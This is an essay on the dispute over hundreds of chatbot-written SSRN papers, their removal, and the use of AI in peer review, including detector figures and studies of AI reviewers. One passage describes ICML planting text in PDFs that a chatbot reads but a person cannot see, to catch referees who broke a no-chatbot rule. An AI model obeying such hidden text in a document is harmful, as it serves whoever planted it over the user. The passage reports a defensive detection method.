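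Sokolov conceded that the authors had not consistently disclosed how much AI they used, and agreed that they should have done so wherever its role was substantial.

Gelman stood by the word "fake". He replied that if you prompt a chatbot to write a 30-page paper and label the result as your own writing without acknowledgement, "that's fake". This is close to the category of fraudulent publication he had described in April. But he had first written "fake papers" when he still thought the account might belong to an impostor, so he was now defending the word for a different reason.

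### Which claims hold up

Sokolov's reply rules out impersonation and, if he is telling the truth, a hoax and an automatic posting system. It doesn't fully rule out squatting, although Gelman thought it did. Sokolov objected to that guess as speculation but did not explain why the authors were posting so fast. Education also remains a possible explanation. Polson had not responded by 29 September, according to Li and An, and Sokolov coauthored only a little over 100 of the 258 papers, so nobody has given a first-hand account of most of them.

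Sokolov has the stronger argument about the collection as a whole. Gelman chose his paper by looking for something interesting. Even if he had drawn it at random, finding one bad paper in a sample of one would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as few as seven bad papers among the 258.

Each man also relied on a paper that is weak evidence about the 258. Gelman glanced at "Bayes with No Shame", dated 24 August, and thought it looked "much more like a real scientific paper", though he didn't have the patience to read it and wondered whether this only showed how convincing chatbots have become. Sokolov cited the remark as evidence that the papers vary in quality. But Gelman had found that paper on arXiv and couldn't find it on SSRN, so it may not belong to the collection. Sokolov's refereed chess paper first appeared on SSRN in December 2023, more than two years before the 2026 papers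 began, and Gelman guessed that a person had written it. The chess paper shows that "all the fake papers" was too sweeping a description of the SSRN page, but it is no evidence about papers that went up at a rate of four a day.

Gelman's suspicion that the authors had not read all their papers is harder to dismiss. At an hour per paper, reading four a day is possible. Checking them is much slower, because someone has to find each quotation in its source and work through each equation. Even at one paper a day, checking all 258 would take longer than the 171 days between the first paper and Horpedahl's count. Coauthors could have divided the work, but if the anonymous commenter is right about the quotations, nobody checked "Theories of Human Connection", the one paper that outsiders have examined closely.

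### SSRN removes the papers

On the day of his post, Gelman saw the number of papers on the page fall from 259 to 99. It later fell to 44 and then to one. Sokolov wrote to SSRN to ask why, and SSRN replied that it was "not able to share the specific reasons".

The *Washington Post* covered the story on 23 September, according to the Taiwanese edition of *The Epoch Times* (2026). Two days later the Korean daily *Segye Ilbo* (2026), relaying foreign press reports, said that SSRN had deleted 257 papers and frozen Polson's account. It also reported SSRN's explanation that Polson's uploads had surged over the past month. The surge explains why SSRN looked at the account, but not what it found there. Welborn (2026), in *Publisher Removes 200 papers University of Chicago Statistician Wrote*, puts the number of deleted papers at 253 and mentions concerns about quality.

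Commenters on Gelman's blog suggested that SSRN might have removed the papers under its published rules. One noted that SSRN says it screens for undisclosed use of AI, which Sokolov has acknowledged. Another quoted a term that limits each registration to a single person and wondered whether the two profiles had caused trouble. SSRN has not publicly confirmed either explanation. Sokolov conceded that the timing, so soon after Gelman's post, might be a coincidence. A commenter named Shiva accused Gelman of getting research removed and said that others should be free to read, criticise and improve it. Gelman told him to take it up with SSRN and offered to link to the papers if the authors posted them elsewhere.

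SSRN explained just as little in another case that autumn. In *36 Preprints Withdrawn*, Elisabeth Bik (2026) describes an author called Edward Mason, many of whose papers criticised people who investigate suspect research, including Bik herself. Of his 36 SSRN preprints, 31 were listed as written between 19 and 29 August. On 4 October, Bik asked SSRN about the preprints' scholarly standards, Mason's identity and the use of AI. SSRN replied the next day that it had taken "appropriate action" and cited confidentiality. By 23 November SSRN had marked all 36 as withdrawn, with a notice that identifies no specific problem.

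Mason's titles remain on his profile, but Polson's papers are gone from SSRN. Outsiders have therefore lost the easiest way to settle the dispute between Gelman and Sokolov, which was to draw twenty of the 258 papers at random and look up every quotation. If none of the twenty had contained an invented quotation, it would have been reasonable to conclude that fewer than about one in seven of the 258 did. SSRN could hardly have assessed each paper on its merits, since reading them all would take one person six weeks, but it could have left the titles up with a notice giving the reason for removal.

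### Gelman's remedies

Gelman had recommended that Polson withdraw the papers and write one article, without a chatbot, explaining why the ideas behind the 258 prompts are important. His model was an article he wrote with the statistician Aki Vehtari on the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years. At 150 words per idea, 258 ideas would take nearly 39,000 words, the length of a short book. To write an article instead, Polson would have to choose the ideas that matter most, which readers of the SSRN page had to do for themselves.

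If the authors still think chatbot-written papers are the best way to share their ideas, Gelman wants each paper to include a first-page footnote explaining how they composed it and an appendix containing the prompts. For a paper that came from a single prompt, the appendix would take up half a page and show almost everything the authors contributed. The appendix would work less well for the process Sokolov describes, because a full record of weeks of exchanges with a chatbot could be longer than the paper. The authors' old notes and drafts would probably reveal more about their contribution than the prompts.

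The footnote seems more useful, especially if it also states who checked what. If an author writes that she compared every quotation with its source, readers can hold her to that claim. A footnote in "Theories of Human Connection" that only disclosed the use of AI would have warned readers to check the quotations before relying on them, but someone would still have had to check them.

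## AI as referee and as checker of papers

Chatbots can do some of that checking. The anonymous commenter who listed the errors in "Theories of Human Connection" apparently had help from one, and Gelman guessed in response that chatbots are more useful for finding errors than for writing original work. This is plausible because a reader can look up a supposedly invented quotation in a few minutes, so a false alarm wastes little time, whereas verifying a whole chatbot-written paper takes far longer.

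"AI peer review" can mean several things. A referee may have a chatbot write the report, with or without the journal's permission. A journal may commission its own AI review and label it. Or someone may use AI to check one thing, such as whether the references exist or whether the code reproduces the tables. Gelman has written little about any of this, mainly that guess and a comment on how one conference punished its referees. Neither deals with the studies that compare AI reviews with human ones. Most of the argument on his blog comes from Hullman.

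### Referees who hand over the job

AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbade its referees to leave reviewing to a chatbot. Many of the referees were authors nominated in their papers' submissions. When the organisers caught a nominated author breaking the rule, they lowered the decision on that author's submission by one level, from spotlight (the more prestigious category) to poster, or from poster to rejection. Fifteen papers went from poster to rejection. A commenter under Hullman's January post approvingly quoted the announcement as evidence that at least one conference imposed consequences.

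Gelman thought the rule was "crazy", because an author with a spotlight paper still got to present it. He compared it to a legal system that makes a rich offender less rich and sends a poor one to jail, and suggested that the demoted papers carry a sign at the poster session saying the author broke the rules. The rule also didn't punish authors whose papers would have been rejected anyway, so the heaviest penalty fell on those whose papers were just good enough to be accepted.

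ICML, a larger machine-learning conference, met Gelman's objection in 2026 by outright rejecting submissions from referees who broke a promise not to use chatbots. These referees had opted into a pool that barred chatbots. According to *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ICML gave referees PDFs with a watermark that a chatbot could read but a person could not see. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that it detected 506 referees who broke the rule, and that a person verified every flagged review. ICML rejected 497 submissions from 398 of these referees. It also removed 51 referees from the pool because they had used a chatbot in more than half of their reviews. The true number of offenders is probably higher, since a referee could have erased the watermark's trace by rewording the chatbot's text.

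The best-known figures for ICLR, another big machine-learning conference, come from Pangram, which sells the detector that produced them. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram analysed all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference, classed 21% of them (about 15,900) as fully AI-generated, and found signs of AI use in over half.

Pangram sells AI detection and so benefits from alarming results, but false positives can't explain much of this one. In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (2026), Hullman cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Pangram wrongly flagged none of 495 human-written passages. That is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, which would account for at most 460 of the 15,900 flagged reviews. The comparison is rough because Epoch probably tested a later version of the program.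 A flag also shows only who wrote the sentences, so a referee who read the paper closely and had a chatbot write up the verdict would get the same label as one who never opened it.

The practice has spread beyond computer science. The newsletter Scalene reports that, by Pangram's measure, nearly 40% of reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* contain some AI-generated text. The economist Joshua Gans, in *What to do about AI referee reports*, guesses that a chatbot wrote all or much of about half the reports he has received this year. One sign is a complaint that the paper lacks formal proofs when the proofs are in the appendix.

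For its 2027 conference, ICLR allowed referees limited help from AI if they disclosed it. About half the reviews of Hullman's submissions then scored above 50% on the AI detector Pangram. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Hullman argues that people treat mandatory disclosure as optional, and that venues should stop referees from using AI as they please. Careful authors, including her, already run their papers through a chatbot before submitting, so a referee who knows less about the subject than they do adds nothing by passing on more chatbot comments. She concedes that AI can help a referee who is expert enough to judge its suggestions, but an editor can't easily tell from a fluent report whether the referee had that expertise.

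### The review death spiral

Referees turn to chatbots partly because they have too much to read. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman reported in June 2026 that ACL, a conference on language processing, had drawn more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission round, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. *TMLR*, a machine-learning journal, used to receive 500 submissions in 60 days and now receives that many in 19. In what researchers call the "review death spiral", overworked referees make more mistakes, which gives weak papers a better chance and encourages authors to submit more of them.

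If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance per submission and its author submits it up to five times, it has a 41% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9⁵). If tired referees let the chance per submission rise to 20%, its overall chance rises to 67%.

This alone doesn't increase the workload. A paper with better odds gets in sooner, so the average number of submissions per weak paper falls from 4.1 to 3.4. The spiral continues only if authors respond to the better odds by writing at least 22% more weak papers, which isn't much when a chatbot can draft one in minutes. Referees whose judgments are noisy also reject good papers, which authors then resubmit. If a good paper's chance of acceptance drops from 60% to 50%, and its author resubmits it until it's accepted, it needs two submissions on average instead of 1.7.

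Hullman describes spending more than an hour and a half reviewing a paper for a respected general science journal. The paper showed every sign of heavy AI use, and its contribution turned out to be marginal. She now gets requests to review such papers a couple of times a week, and has started to decline when she is confident that AI wrote most or all of the text. She and Auyon Siddiq, who had drawn attention to Polson's preprints in August, wrote a statement for reviewers. It is meant to make such refusals normal and to tell journals that they need better policies than asking for disclosure of AI use. Gelman gave feedback on the statement but is not an author.

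A calculation in another of Hullman's posts shows that turning away papers because a detector flags them can do as much harm as good. Suppose that, of 100 submissions, the authors wrote 40 themselves, left both the thinking and the writing to a chatbot in another 40, and had a chatbot write up their own ideas in the remaining 20. A nearly perfect detector flags 60 papers, of which 40 deserve to be turned away. If losing a good paper does twice as much harm as letting a bad one through, the 20 mistakes cancel out the 40 correct decisions.

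Hullman devised this example for conferences that reject papers without review. A referee who declines does less damage, because the editor can ask someone else. But the next person may be less careful, or may hand the paper to a chatbot. Hullman acknowledges that widespread refusals could make reviewing noisier for a while, but thinks the risk is worth taking.

### What a journal can safely automate

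Journals could also use AI openly to reduce the load. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, the position paper behind her June post, Hullman (2026) distinguishes integrity checks from "epistemic filters." An integrity check looks for plagiarism, fake citations, or results that the authors' own data and code don't reproduce. A paper that fails has a serious problem, though passing doesn't show that it is good. An epistemic filter ranks or rejects papers using supposed signs of quality, such as preregistration, statistical significance or successful replication. Hullman surveyed 23 recent papers that link machine-detectable signals to research quality. She found that the literature tends to shift from integrity checks to epistemic filters, often citing science reformers as though they had already settled what good research is.

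One of Hullman's examples is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. If 80% of the versions agree, that doesn't mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true, because the versions aren't a random sample. An analyst can raise the agreement rate by adding ten trivial variants of a mistaken analysis. AI also increases the number of checks needed. Economists typically run about 50 per paper, but according to one proposal Hullman discusses, they would now need about 7,000 to keep the rate of false discoveries the same.

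Authors also adapt to whatever journals reward. If a program gives credit for preregistration and robustness checks, researchers will shift effort to those from theory and measurement, which are harder to score. This is close to Gelman's argument that honesty and transparency are not enough. For a study as noisy as the one on beautiful parents, a filter for statistical significance would do harm, because only a greatly exaggerated estimate could pass it.

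Hullman argues that no AI reviewer can resist gaming, because authors will tailor their papers to any signal that determines who gets attention. She is replying to researchers who want to keep AI out of reviewing until it can. Good work also doesn't always show the expected signs. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate. Hullman asks developers to state what each signal is supposed to reveal and on what assumptions, how it should affect the decision, and how authors are likely to respond.

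Her distinction works better for some integrity checks than for others. A fake citation is always a defect, but a sound study of confidential medical records may fail a test that requires public data, so even integrity checks need someone who can grant exceptions.

In her later post on ICLR, Hullman suggests that conferences run validated checks themselves, reject some papers based on those checks, and pass anything contestable to the referees, who would concentrate on novelty and importance. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper for the journal *Management Science*, likewise proposes that the review process start with an AI layer that the journal controls. It argues that referees already use AI in secret, so journals can only choose whether to govern the practice.

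### How many planted errors AI finds

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that it matters who runs the check. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Twelve AI systems then reviewed the altered papers, along with clean copies to measure false alarms.

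Referees who ask for a report with a one-sentence prompt get very different results depending on the chatbot. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors with such a prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, Claude found 53.3% and Gemini 37.3%. The team's own system, Skepthical, which must open the cited papers and run calculations, found 70.6%. On the machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 76.7%, and GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions did about as well. A conference that chose and tested one tool could catch far more errors than referees who each give a quick prompt to whatever chatbot they have.

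The systems were weakest on citations. Some of the planted errors were misdescriptions of real papers, the kind of mistake Gelman found when he looked up who had cited his zombie paper. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. One of the others, the coding agent Claude Code, could download papers from arXiv but never did.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so a journal that automatically rejected papers because of them would often be wrong. AI systems planted the errors and did most of the scoring, and a person checked the scoring of detections for only one paper.

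In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran a similar test in psychology, the field where Gelman's criticism began. He planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. From one paper Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged that these were missing. This gap is serious because forking paths are hard to spot when a paper leaves out the analyses its authors tried. Litvak didn't test human referees on the same papers, and they may miss such omissions too.

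### Whether AI reviews are better than expert ones

An error count can't show whether a paper is worth publishing. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out novelty, significance and the adequacy of experiments. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, attempted a broader comparison. Gary King is a political scientist at Harvard, where his institute pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before they go to a journal. The study used 124 of these drafts and the 134 human reviews they received between 2019 and 2026. The reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

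Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and once with a specially written prompt and web access. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and incorrect claims appeared at about a third of the human rate. Because AI judges may favour AI prose, King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

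In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) collects several objections to the study. Almost all the papers were quantitative. An AI generated the criteria for the comparison, and nobody checked them against criteria people had drawn up independently. The editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects, in which case they could have mistaken a thorough review for a correct one. Erz still credits the study with extensive robustness checks and believes chatbots are excellent at reviewing papers.

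The instructions to the human reviewers limit the result more than any of these objections do. The service told them to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on whether the paper suited a particular journal or met a specific standard. So the study shows that AI gives authors better feedback by these measures, but not that it is better at deciding what to publish. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether either kind of review led to a better paper.

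Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study they cite, which covered 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors preferred the AI-written reviews on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, an automated referee, had scientists judge reviews point by point. By that test GPT-5.2, an older model, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The results probably differ because both the models and the judges differed, but together they make it hard to argue that AI feedback is useless.

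Ordinary refereeing is also a low standard for AI to beat. In *What’s next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder, an area chair at NeurIPS who uses referees' reports to recommend whether to accept papers, finds most of the reports of little help. Wilder thinks chatbots can already assess soundness better than the average review does.

A sound paper isn't necessarily worth publishing. An AI reviewer could do the calculation that discredits the study of beautiful parents if someone supplied a plausible effect size. Choosing that size takes knowledge of the subject, and deciding whether the question deserves space in a journal depends on what researchers in the field value. Hullman fears that if referees stop making such judgments, fields will move away from what their members care about. Referees may not notice the change, because people often adopt a chatbot's preferences and mistake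 them for their own.

### Whether AI review would slow the flood

Checking AI's comments is a bigger obstacle to reviewing everything with AI than paying for them. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, so a conference with 20,000 submissions would pay around $6,000. Refine.ink, a commercial service that two economics societies are adding to their journals' submission process, cost about $50 per paper. But the best system made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. If an editor needed two minutes to check each one, the average paper would take about an hour and 40 minutes, roughly as long as Hullman spent on her review. AI saves labour only if people can trust most of its comments without checking them.

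A shared AI reviewer could reduce the role of luck in resubmission. The weak paper's chance of acceptance rises from 10% to 41% because each journal uses different referees. If every journal used the same program and it always gave the same answer, an unrevised paper that failed once would fail everywhere, so its overall chance would stay at 10%. That consistency would also let an author run the program at home and revise the paper until it passed everywhere. Readers would benefit somewhat because the published version would contain fewer wrong numbers and fake references, though it might still contain no worthwhile ideas.

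Faster reviews could lead people to submit even more weak papers. The months-long wait for a decision is one of the few remaining deterrents, and an author who got an answer within a day could try five journals in a week.

Limits on submissions address this more directly. ICLR now allows 20 per author, which Hullman considers far too many. She prefers the approach of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, which allows five, has dropped anonymity, and requires authors to explain their paper in a video. If a weak paper could be submitted only twice in total, it would have a 36% chance of getting in even with tired referees who accept one in five, compared with 41% for five tries with the stricter referees. But a limit at one conference can't achieve that, because the author can always send the paper to another.
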